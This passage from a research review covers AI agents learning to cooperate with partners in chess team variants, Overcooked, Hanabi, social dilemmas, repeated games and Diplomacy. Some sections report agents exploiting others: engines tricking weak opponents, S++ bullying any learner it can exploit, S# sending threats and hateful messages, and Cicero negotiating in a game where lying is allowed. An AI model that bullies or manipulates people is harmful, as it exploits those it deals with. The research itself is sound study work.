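| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| A second Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three partner-aware engines beat Leela in both team versions but lost heavily to it at ordinary chess, so greater chess skill can't explain their success. The contrast is greatest for the tree agent, which won about 60% in hand and brain but scored almost nothing against Leela at ordinary chess.

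A second Maia is as similar to the weak partner as an engine can be, yet it did far worse than Leela in both versions (last row of the table). So it is not true that any engine weaker than Leela would have suited Maia better.

Leela's superhuman skill still helped the team. When Maia played without a brain and chose all its own moves, it scored 40% against the team of Leela and Maia. Leela's choice of pieces therefore improved on Maia's unaided play, even though Leela did not adapt its choices to Maia. A weaker engine that took its partner into account helped the team more.

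### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

To find out where the gains came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced the chance of winning, in percentage points. In the look-ahead agent's tag-team games, its own moves lost 1.37 points on average and Leela's lost 1.16, so the agent did about 0.2 points worse per move. But its Maia teammate lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's Maia lost 4.21. That difference of 0.84 points was four times the agent's own shortfall.

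The two Maias were identical, so the engines paired with them must have caused the gap. Hamade and colleagues distinguished two immediate causes, which they called helping and tricking. An engine helps by leaving its partner in positions where the partner makes smaller mistakes on its next turn, and tricks by leaving the weak opponent in positions where it makes larger ones.

The look-ahead agent both tricked the opposing Maia and helped its own. Its moves increased the opposing Maia's loss on the next turn by 1.38 points. They reduced its own Maia's loss by 1.88 points when Leela moved in between, but by only 0.61 when the opposing Maia did. Hamade and colleagues think the agent preferred to set a trap when the weak opponent was about to move. The attuned agent tricked the opposing Maia slightly, by 0.25 points, and helped its own Maia no more than Leela did. Some of the attuned agent's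 gain, and some of the tree agent's, came from effects further ahead.

In hand and brain, the tree agent was the most successful engine, even though its Maia partner played moves about 0.2 points worse than those it would have chosen alone. The team benefited from its opponents' larger mistakes. When the tree agent steered its partner to a different piece, the opponents' next move lost 4.8 points on average, compared with 3.8 after similar corrections by Leela.

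The win-shares therefore measure more than how good a teammate each engine is. These engines benefited from information about how weak players behave, which they used both to help the Maia on their own team and to trick the Maia on the other. Training rewarded the attuned agent for winning, and the look-ahead agent chose moves by their chance of winning, so neither method favored helping the partner over tricking the opponent. Only the help would matter in a task with no opponent, and the tree agent's 60% in hand and brain does not show that it would provide any help there.

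### Partners the engines did not know

The engines also had an advantage in the main results because they were designed for the same Maia that they played with. Hamade and colleagues therefore tried other partners. Engines designed for Maia 1900, which imitates stronger players, also worked well with Maia 1100. Engines designed for Maia 1100 didn't always work well with Maia 1900, possibly because they took risks to set traps that Maia 1900 didn't fall for.

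Another test used 23 versions of Maia, each trained to imitate one Lichess player rated between 1400 and 1900. The look-ahead agent had no model of that player, so it used the general Maia with the nearest rating. Its median score in tag team fell from 66.5% to 53.3%, but its team still beat Leela's by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23. A general model of how people at a similar level play was therefore usually enough for a small advantage.

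Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, until it was about as strong as Maia 1100. Engines designed to play with one of these partners lost when paired with the other. Since the two partners were similarly strong, the engines must have adapted to a particular style of play as well as to a level of skill. This resembles the problem of conventions, except that here the strong engine had learned to fit an existing partner and the new partner made different mistakes.

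Every partner in these experiments was an engine, and Hamade and colleagues proposed tests with human players as a next step. A model of a Lichess player can imitate that person's past games, but it does not adapt during a match. A human partner might learn what the strong engine's moves are for, or become confused and play worse, so the engine's advantage with a real person could be larger or smaller than 53.3% suggests.

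## Can self-play train a partner that works well with people?

Self-play requires only a game, a reward and a copy of the program to play with, so researchers can apply it to a common-payoff game by giving both players the same score. Carroll and colleagues did this in 2019 to test their prediction that programs trained by self-play would work poorly with people. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

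### The kitchen experiment

To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. The five kitchens pose different problems:

- In Cramped Room, the cooks have so little space that they easily collide.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different part of the work.
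- In Coordination Ring, the cooks block each other unless they go round in the same direction.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

Carroll and colleagues trained three main kinds of agent with the same reinforcement learning algorithm but different partners. The self-play agent trained with a copy of itself. The population agents trained in a group of three, in which an altered copy of the best agent regularly replaced the worst. The human-aware agent trained with an imitator, a network trained to predict what a person would do next. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to train this imitator and the other half to train a second one, which played the human's part when they tested every agent.

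The human-aware agent also began training with self-play, then gradually switched to training with the imitator. Without the initial self-play, agents in most kitchens never learned to cook well and left the work to the imitator.

The self-play and population agents scored extremely well with copies of themselves. Their scores dropped sharply with the simulated human, and they struggled to do as well as a plain imitator in the same role. Some drop was inevitable, because the simulated human cooked less well than a trained agent. To estimate how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the simulated human and used its score as an upper limit. That agent scored far higher than the self-play agents, so the simulated human could have done much better with a suitable partner. The human-aware agent came closer to the upper limit, although it had trained with a different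 imitator.

### Real people adapt

Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. Teams with the human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two, but their advantage was smaller than with the simulated human. In some cases they outscored pairs of people.

The human-aware agent's lead over the self-play agent also depends on which games are counted. After inspecting the recordings, the researchers removed 41 of roughly 300 games because the person did nothing, the recording was too short, or the person mainly got in the agent's way to see what would happen. The human-aware agent did significantly better than the self-play agent when those games were excluded (p = .01), but its lead just missed significance when they were included (p = .06). Its lead over the population agents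 remained significant either way. Removing the games makes sense for measuring teamwork between willing partners, but some users do test a machine's limits.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap narrowed because people learned the agents' habits. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always carried soup away by the same route, even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to stay out of the way. In Coordination Ring, the agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way. A team can therefore score reasonably well only because the human adapts to the agent.

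### Hanabi and private codes

People can learn to walk around a stubborn cook within a minute, but a partner's secret code is harder to work out. The card game Hanabi rewards such codes. Players try to build five stacks, one for each colour, counting up from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. They can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of a few hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

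A hint such as "these two are red" conveys little by itself, and hints are scarce, so good players give them a second meaning. People often treat a hint about a single card as a suggestion to play it. Copies of a program can settle on any second meaning, even one that a stranger would struggle to guess. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learned agents from separate training runs, and the pairs scored only slightly above zero.

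Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, discourages arbitrary codes. Suppose two strangers must each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Copies of a program trained by self-play will settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But two programs trained separately have only a one-in-nine chance of choosing the same lever, so they average about 0.11. They would do better if both pulled the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out.

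Other-Play leads programs to this answer by shuffling interchangeable labels during training. If J(a, b) is the average score when strategies a and b play together, self-play looks for the strategy π with the highest J(π, π). Other-Play looks for the highest value of

average over relabellings φ of J(π, φ(π))

where φ(π) is the same strategy with the labels swapped. A program that always pulls the third lever now meets a partner that pulls the seventh, so the habit stops paying. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so a code in which "red" means "play your newest card" fails when the partner's version uses "blue" for the same message.

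This removes only choices that depend on interchangeable labels. It doesn't teach a program the conventions people use, which it can't deduce from the rules of the game.

### Score and preference in Hanabi

In 2021, Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, an agent whose hand-written rules follow common human conventions. Teams scored similarly with either agent, but people clearly preferred SmartBot.

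*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports average scores with human partners of 15.8 for Other-Play and 15 for the best rule-based agents, compared with 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. These figures come from different groups of players, so small differences between them mean little. Still, they suggest that Other-Play had largely solved the problem of near-zero scores with strangers but left people dissatisfied with it as a partner.

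In a study with 241 participants, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that some learned agents, those trained by off-belief learning, were among the highest rated. The simplest version of these agents relies only on information from the game and ignores what a partner's habits might imply, so a person can understand it without learning any private conventions.

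Since score and preference can differ, researchers need to measure both. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) introduces questionnaires for this purpose. Its participants included 94 people who each played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

### Training with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used the kitchen game again to test a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent with these 96 partners. Because the partners' networks no longer changed, the new agent had to adapt to them.

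Training with the weaker versions was essential. With a simulated human, the new agent's team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had trained only with the finished versions. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. An agent that trains only with skilled partners gets no practice working with one who stands in the way or leaves a pot half full.

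The researchers also recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with self-play, population or human-aware agents. People also preferred it to each of the others, though only narrowly to the human-aware agent (p = 0.047). One participant said some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me". The Fictitious Co-Play agent's use of the two cooking pots also resembled that of people, who used both about equally, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one.

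Self-play therefore produced a good partner for people without any human data, but only after the researchers replaced the agent's single copy of itself with a varied group of partners. A group trained together would not have had the same effect, because agents that train with one another in a common-payoff game tend to settle on the same way of playing. Strouse and colleagues therefore trained the 32 partners separately.

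### Partners from a generative model

Even 96 partners cover only some of the ways people might cook. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed GAMMA, a method that creates new partners during training. It uses a generative model, a network that produces new examples similar to those it learned from. One part of the network summarizes a player's behavior in a recorded game as 16 numbers. Another part uses these numbers and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Drawing 16 new numbers therefore creates a new partner, perhaps with a style between those of two known ones. The agent trains with a different generated partner in every game.

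The recordings can come from simulated partners, people or both. In GAMMA HA (for human-adaptive), the model learns from simulated partners first. The researchers then adjust it with a small number of human games and draw mostly from styles like those in the human games.

Eighty people played with nine types of agent in two difficult kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second adds tomatoes, so a cook who misreads the partner's plan can spoil a soup with the wrong ingredient. The table gives the average team scores for seven of the agents. The MEP (maximum entropy population) method rewards variety among the simulated partners.

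| Partners in training | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play group | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA model of that group | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| MEP group | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA model of that group | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Imitator of people (the 2019 method) | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA model of human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA HA (MEP group and human games) | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The generative model roughly doubled the score of Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, and GAMMA HA had the highest average in each. But GAMMA HA's lead over the 2019 method in Multi-strategy Counter was not statistically significant (p = 0.43), and neither was the model's improvement on the MEP group in Counter Circuit.

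A generative model also can't supply strategies that are missing from its recordings. Liang and colleagues trained one on another group of simulated partners, none of which had learned to use tomatoes. The resulting agent never learned to use them either, and it scored only 34.7 with people in Multi-strategy Counter.

In the table, training with an imitator of people did about twice as well as Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, which contradicts the earlier finding that Fictitious Co-Play does better. Liang and colleagues built their Fictitious Co-Play group from 8 self-play agents, while Strouse and colleagues used 32. But when Strouse and colleagues tried a group of 8, deliveries with a simulated human fell only from 10.6 to 9.1, so group size alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. Whether human data is worth collecting may depend on the kitchen and on how each team built its agents.

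### Searching for difficult partners

GAMMA draws its partners at random, so an agent may spend much of its training with partners it already handles well. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GOAT, which adds to GAMMA an adversary that searches for partners with whom the agent does badly.

An adversary with no other goal would choose useless partners. In one test it settled on a partner that stood still in a corner. GOAT's adversary therefore maximizes a quantity called regret. For a partner p and the agent in training π,

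regret = J(p, p) − J(π, p)

Suppose a partner who makes tomato soup scores 100 with a copy of itself but only 40 with the agent. The regret is the difference, 60, so the agent has something to learn from this partner. A partner who stands in a corner scores 0 with a copy of itself. If the agent cooks alone and scores 20 with this partner, the regret is −20. An adversary looking for the lowest team score would choose the partner in the corner, but GOAT's adversary chooses the soup maker because it looks for the highest regret.

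Regret alone wouldn't prevent sabotage. In earlier methods that rewarded partners for being incompatible with others, agents could learn a secret handshake, cooperating with anyone who returned it and sabotaging everyone else. GOAT's adversary can only choose the numbers that go into a generative model trained on cooperative games. It can't change the model, so it can't teach a partner to do this.

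Forty people played with GOAT and five other types of agent. In Multi-strategy Counter, teams with GOAT scored 38% more than teams with the previous best method in the comparison. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's scores did not differ significantly from those of MEP or of GAMMA trained on the MEP group, perhaps because all three were close to the highest possible score.

### One partner, many kitchens

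All of these repairs change the training partner. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that researchers could instead keep self-play and train one agent on many different layouts. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, and the agent trains in them with only a copy of itself.

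The first test of the idea used a simpler game, in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. Agents trained by self-play on one fixed grid adopt a convention, such as the red agent going up and the blue agent going down, and fail with partners that learned the reverse. Fictitious Co-Play produces an agent that can go to whichever green square its partner doesn't, but that agent fails if the green squares move slightly.

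Jha and colleagues trained the cross-environment agent on games that each had different starting positions and green squares. They then tested it on the original grid, which they had left out of its training, with partners from separate training runs. It scored 0.931, while a perfectly adaptable player would score 0.955.

Training in new kitchens helps prepare an agent for new partners. Two copies of an agent trained in a single kitchen can repeat the first routine that works, but a memorized route is useless in a kitchen with a different layout. An agent trained in many kitchens has to learn rules that depend on the situation, such as going to whichever pot is free, and separate training runs are more likely to arrive at the same rules. Jha and colleagues describe these as general norms of cooperation.

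In a study with people, the cross-environment agent outscored agents trained with populations of partners and received better ratings than every other method tested. Agents from the older methods need new training for each kitchen, so the cross-environment agent has a practical advantage even where the scores are close.

The studies don't produce a single ranking, because they compared different methods. GOAT's score in Multi-strategy Counter may be the best with people so far, but Chaudhary and colleagues did not compare GOAT with GAMMA HA, which had the highest scores in the earlier study. All the comparisons come from short games in small kitchens, mostly with strangers recruited online, so they can't show how these agents would do with someone who works with them for months.

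### How much of self-play survives

Carroll and colleagues used the same learning algorithm for the self-play agent and the human-aware agent, so changing the training partner was enough to improve the results. They also tested a planner that did not learn. It calculated a nearly perfect joint plan for both cooks, carried out its own first step and then recalculated. It did very well with a copy of itself but poorly with the simulated human, because its plans assumed a partner as quick and efficient as itself. A planner that knew exactly how the simulated human would act did much better. With an inaccurate model of the human, however, the planner often got stuck in a loop, so planning around a model of the human helps only if the model is accurate enough.

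Self-play also remains useful for learning the task. It provided the human-aware agent's first cooking skills, the partners in Fictitious Co-Play and many of the games from which GAMMA learned. It can also help to build a model of people. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained a network by self-play in many kitchens and then trained it further on recordings of people. They reasoned that people cook more like experts than like a random network, so the network would only have to learn from the recordings how people differ from experts. The resulting model needed far less human data and worked better in new kitchens. Agents trained with it were better partners than self-play agents, although the tests used simulated people.

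Cross-environment training shows that an agent can train adequately with a copy of itself if the tasks vary enough. But the assumption that an agent can rely on its partner to behave like a copy does not carry over from Go. In a kitchen, a partner who behaves differently can leave the two cooks waiting at different pots.

All these methods also assume that both cooks want the same thing and that the designers know what it is. None of these experiments gave the two cooks different goals. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach a task. An agent rewarded only for making soup has no reason to let a beginner practise.

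## What happens in games where players must compromise?

The two cooks in the kitchen game shared one score. In a mixed-motive game the players' goals partly conflict, so an agent that knows the task and can predict its partner must also decide how much to take for itself. Agents trained by the same reinforcement learning method, each learning only from its own rewards, can end up sharing or fighting.

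### Apples and wolves

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates by picking one of two options. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) objected in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that real cooperation takes many steps. People have to learn how to cooperate or how to take advantage, and one may be harder to learn. The researchers built two simple video games to study this difference.

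In Gathering, two players walk around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. An apple grows back some time after a player takes it. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice disappears from the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no points, but the shooter can collect all the apples while the other player is gone.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf nearby receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Some wolves learned to find each other before hunting together, while others learned to find the prey and wait for the second wolf.

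Each agent was a small neural network that learned by trial and error. It treated the other agent as part of its surroundings and did not reason about what that agent was learning. After 40 million steps of Gathering, agents fired more often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed a rival for longer. When apples were plentiful, agents mostly left each other alone, because one agent couldn't pick apples fast enough to gain from having them all to itself. In Wolfpack, agents hunted together more often when the bonus for joint captures was bigger.

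Leibo and colleagues then compared two sizes of network. The larger networks were more aggressive than the smaller ones in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because the extra capacity went into learning whichever behaviour was both difficult and well rewarded. In Gathering that was aggression, since an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player but needs good aim to hit a moving rival. In Wolfpack it was cooperation, because hunting in a pair takes coordination, while a wolf hunting alone can ignore the other wolf.

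Capacity had opposite effects in the two games, which the payoffs alone would not have revealed. The researchers matched agents from conditions that produced peaceful play and agents from conditions that produced aggressive play with one another, then entered the average scores in a table like the one for the prisoner's dilemma. Both games produced tables with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

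Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. This is also surprising, because under grim trigger, a player who cares more about the future has more reason to cooperate. In Gathering, patient agents probably defected more because the reward for removing a rival comes later, when the apples grow back.

The experiment used tiny networks that learned habits, and it compared only two sizes. It is still a counterexample to two common guesses, that more capable agents will be more ruthless and that they will be more cooperative.

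### Training on conflict, then meeting something else

Leibo and colleagues trained and tested their agents in the same game, so the results don't show whether habits from one kind of game carry over to another. *Transfer of conflict and cooperation from experienced games to new games* (Spiliopoulos, 2015) tested this in a simulation. Its networks could play unfamiliar games because every game had two players with two choices each, so eight numbers were enough to describe the payoffs. The network took in those numbers and returned a probability for each choice.

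Spiliopoulos used seven classes of game, including zero-sum games, prisoner's dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games without conflict, in which one pair of choices gives both players their best result. In each training run, a population of ten networks played 70,000 random games from one class with changing partners. Another population trained on a mixture of all seven. After every game, a network adjusted itself towards the choice that would have been best against its opponent's. He then switched learning off and gave the networks 1,000 games from each class.

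The table shows average payoffs for five of the eight populations, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Trained on | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag Hunt | No conflict | Mixture of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum games | −0.106 | 0.016 | −0.029 | −0.125 |
| Prisoner's dilemmas | −0.109 | 0.006 | −0.201 | −0.179 |
| Stag Hunts | 0.379 | 0.638 | 0.628 | 0.324 |
| Games without conflict | 0.348 | 0.626 | 0.639 | 0.291 |
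| Mixture of all seven | −0.078 | 0.136 | 0.570 | 0.127 |

Training on zero-sum games made networks worse at cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, both networks defected in 95% of games. In Stag Hunts, when a pair did coordinate, it settled on the safe equilibrium 96% of the time rather than the one that gave both players a higher payoff. Even in games without conflict, pairs trained on zero-sum games found the best outcome for both players only 7% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing at random. Training on Stag Hunts led to payoffs at least as high as zero-sum training did in every class of game.

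But the damage isn't limited to zero-sum games, since training on prisoner's dilemmas was slightly worse on average. The networks mostly carried over a crude habit. Spiliopoulos showed this by gradually changing one game into another, from a prisoner's dilemma to a Stag Hunt, then to a game without conflict, then to Chicken and back. Most networks trained on a single class of game kept making much the same choice as the game changed. The Stag Hunt networks almost never both defected in the prisoner's dilemma, but this was because they had not learned to tell the two games apart, not because they were generous.

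The networks trained on the mixture of games learned to tell the games apart. Both players defected in 90% of prisoner's dilemmas, and they found the best joint outcome in 84% of games without conflict. Although these networks understood the games better than the Stag Hunt networks did, their average payoff was much lower (0.127 versus 0.324), partly because mutual defection has such a low payoff.

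Partners in the simulation changed after every game and could not recognise each other, so the networks could not build trust or punish each other. Experiments with people agree with the simulation in one respect. Spiliopoulos cites studies in which people who had first played a coordination game cooperated more in a later prisoner's dilemma, but he knew of none that had started people on zero-sum games.

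### An algorithm with several strategies

When the same two players meet repeatedly, they can build trust and punish each other, and many equilibria are possible. An agent needs a way to find one that its partner will accept, and with a human partner it has perhaps fifty rounds to find it.

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms for repeated games, using the 144 types of game with two players and two choices each, three game lengths and six measures of success. Algorithms that minimize regret, the central idea in the champion poker programs, did poorly, and three of them had average ranks between 17th and 19th. Although counterfactual regret minimization has succeeded in some mixed-motive games, these results show that the method does not carry over everywhere. A version of tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the other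 games.

An algorithm called S++ came first or second on every measure at every length. It does not learn a strategy from nothing. It uses the description of the game to work out a set of ready-made strategies, which the researchers call experts:

- Five trigger strategies each propose a way of sharing the payoffs and punish a partner who departs from it.
- Five followers propose the same kinds of deal but do not punish.
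- One strategy guards against the worst case, as Ann did with her coin.
- The other two are a preventative strategy and a simple reinforcement learner.

S++ also keeps an aspiration level α, the average payoff it currently treats as achievable. For each expert it estimates the highest payoff that expert could bring, and sets aside those that fall short of α. It picks one of the rest, follows it for m rounds and receives an average payoff R. Then it updates its aspiration:

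new α = λᵐ × old α + (1 − λᵐ) × R

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the level changes. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that α starts at 4 and λᵐ is 0.9. A payoff of 4 is what Bob received from his unfair arrangement with Ann, so at this level only plans of that kind qualify. If the partner refuses and both defect, R is 1 and α falls to 3.7, then to 3.43, 3.19 and 2.97. After four attempts, mutual cooperation at 3 points a round is good enough to consider.

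In Chicken, S++ tends to start by bullying a copy of itself, then turn to fair cooperation when bullying fails. It tends to give in to a partner that won't stop bullying. When it discovered that bullying worked against one particular learning algorithm, it kept doing it. S++ cooperates well with equals, but it has no commitment to fairness that would protect a weaker partner.

### What talking added

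S++ had more trouble cooperating with people than with other algorithms. In an earlier study, *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014), 58 people played four repeated games of at least 50 rounds each, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a program. S++ earned about as much with people as people earned with one another, and when it played with a copy of itself, it earned more than people did. Matching people's earnings is limited evidence of success, because people did not cooperate much either. Crandall and colleagues report that, across four games, S++ and a person reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds.

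The cooperative outcome here means the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome with the highest product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player can guarantee 1. Mutual cooperation gives a product of (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, while Bob's arrangement with Ann gives (1.5 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 1.5. The measure therefore favours deals with large total gains that are split reasonably evenly.

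The researchers then added what economists call cheap talk, which is nonbinding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The new algorithm, S#, could send messages from a fixed list before each round. Each expert's plan could be put into words, so S# could announce the plan it was about to carry out. It also preferred experts whose plans agreed with its partner's latest proposal.

In the final study, 66 people played three games with each other or with S#, again without knowing which. Talking doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Without messages, neither kind of pair cooperated often. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later study, also notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them.

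Copies of S# did best. Even without messages, they cooperated as often as pairs of people who could talk, and with messages they were far more consistent. Crandall and colleagues attribute the gap to two habits. Once both sides had begun to cooperate, S# usually kept cooperating, while many people tried defecting and nearly always ended up worse off. S# also typically did what it said it would, while a sizable share of the people broke some of their promises. The researchers estimated that if the people had been as loyal and honest as S#, with nothing else changed, they would have done nearly as well as the copies.

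S# sent significantly more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise. Its reliability came from its design rather than from skill at winning. Its messages and moves had the same source, and its selection rule made it slow to abandon an arrangement that worked.

The S# study hid which partner was a machine, which matters because people tend to cooperate less with partners they know to be machines. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* tested language-model agents with 1,152 people and found that agents instructed to be fair drew as much cooperation as human partners, while selfish and unconditionally cooperative agents did not. S# also knew all the payoffs and had only one partner. With more players, an agent must choose whom to cooperate with.

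### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In the board game Diplomacy, players need allies to get far, although only one player can win. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each player starts with three or four. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its place, move, or support another unit's action, including another player's unit, and fleets can also carry armies across water. Players need allies because attacks usually need support.

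If the survivors agree to a draw, a common scoring rule divides the square of each player's number of centres by the sum of all the squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average one-seventh, or 14.3%.

Researchers often use a version of Diplomacy called no-press, in which players can't talk and can cooperate only through their orders. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play, without any human games. A player may have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, so DORA can't consider them all. One network proposes promising combinations and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA then calculates an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, and during training it looks for better options by changing the orders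 of a few neighbouring units. This equilibrium provides the training targets for both networks, whereas AlphaZero learned its forecasts from the final results of games.

The researchers first tried a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, with the same map and nearly the same rules. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score, corrected for luck, was 78%. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of their games, so DORA, like the champions that Zhou and Riis describe, had serious weaknesses even though it could beat the best people.

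The researchers then trained DORA on the full game and tested it in groups of seven. One rival was SearchBot, an earlier agent that learned from human games and looked one turn ahead. Another, listed in the table as the human-start agent, began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play. Throughout training, it kept the human-based network that proposed its moves.

| One player | Six others | Score of the one player |
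|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

A single SearchBot was almost helpless against six copies of DORA, but DORA also scored below average against six SearchBots. DORA did even worse against agents from a second run of its own training, which differed from the first only in its random starting point.

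The map, the orders and the training method stayed almost the same in this comparison, so the large number of possible moves can't explain the failure. The number of players changed, and with it the need for allies. Two players who attack a third must agree on which unit moves and which one supports it. A support order works only if it matches the move exactly, so an agent wastes its turn if it supports an advance into one province while its ally advances into another. Each way of dividing the work can be an equilibrium, as left and right were in the corridor, and each population had settled on its own equilibrium.

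DORA's average of 11% came from games against other programs. It shows that self-play did not make DORA superhuman against these opponents, though the score is not low enough to call the agent useless.

### Staying close to human play

The human-start agent's 36.3% suggested a remedy, but starting from human games is not enough if later training drifts away from them. In the next year's work, Bakhtin and colleagues built in a penalty for straying. They first trained a network to imitate people, which gives a probability τ for each possible set of orders. During planning, an agent with strategy π then maximizes

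expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

where D measures how far the probabilities in π are from the human ones, and λ sets how much that distance counts. After enough rounds of planning, the agent's probability for an action a becomes proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the average score that the action would have brought.

Suppose an unusual move is worth 0.30 and the usual one 0.25, and people choose the unusual move 1% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the agent picks the unusual move about 1.6% of the time, hardly more than people do. With λ = 0.01 it does so about 60% of the time, and with λ = 0.001 almost always. At high values of λ the agent nearly imitates people, and as λ falls it departs from human habits for smaller and smaller advantages.

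The new agent, Diplodocus, uses both. When it predicts what everyone is likely to do, it assumes a mixture of player types, with λ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1. When it chooses its own orders, it normally uses the lowest value, at which the penalty barely counts. Most of the fix is therefore in how it predicts other players. It assumes that allies and enemies will act roughly like people, then looks for a strong reply. The human-aware agent in the kitchen experiments used the same idea, but the players Diplodocus predicts are somewhat better than the imitator, because the planning step removes many of their worst blunders.

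Four agents played 50 games each in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. This table shows the agents and the best-ranked person, among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Player | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 |
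| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 |

The two versions of Diplodocus each trained with a different mixture of player types. BRBot trained to play as well as possible against programs that only imitated human players.

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too wide to conclude from this evidence alone that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. In separate games among programs, though, Diplodocus scored 28–29% and BRBot 18%. DORA's result is clearer. It was trained with the self-play method that had mastered the two-player game, but it played below average among people, and every agent whose training took human play into account did much better. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would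 most like to cooperate with.

### Cicero and the question of honesty

In ordinary Diplomacy, players spend most of their time negotiating in private, and they are free to lie. Meta's Diplomacy team described Cicero, an agent for this version, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022).

Cicero combines a planner from the same family as Diplodocus with a language model trained on messages from human games. The planner uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player will do. It then chooses Cicero's orders, as well as mutually beneficial orders for the player Cicero is about to message. The language model writes a message that fits these orders. Filters remove messages that make no sense or reveal too much, such as one that would warn the victim of an attack. When replies arrive, the planner runs again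 and may choose different orders.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

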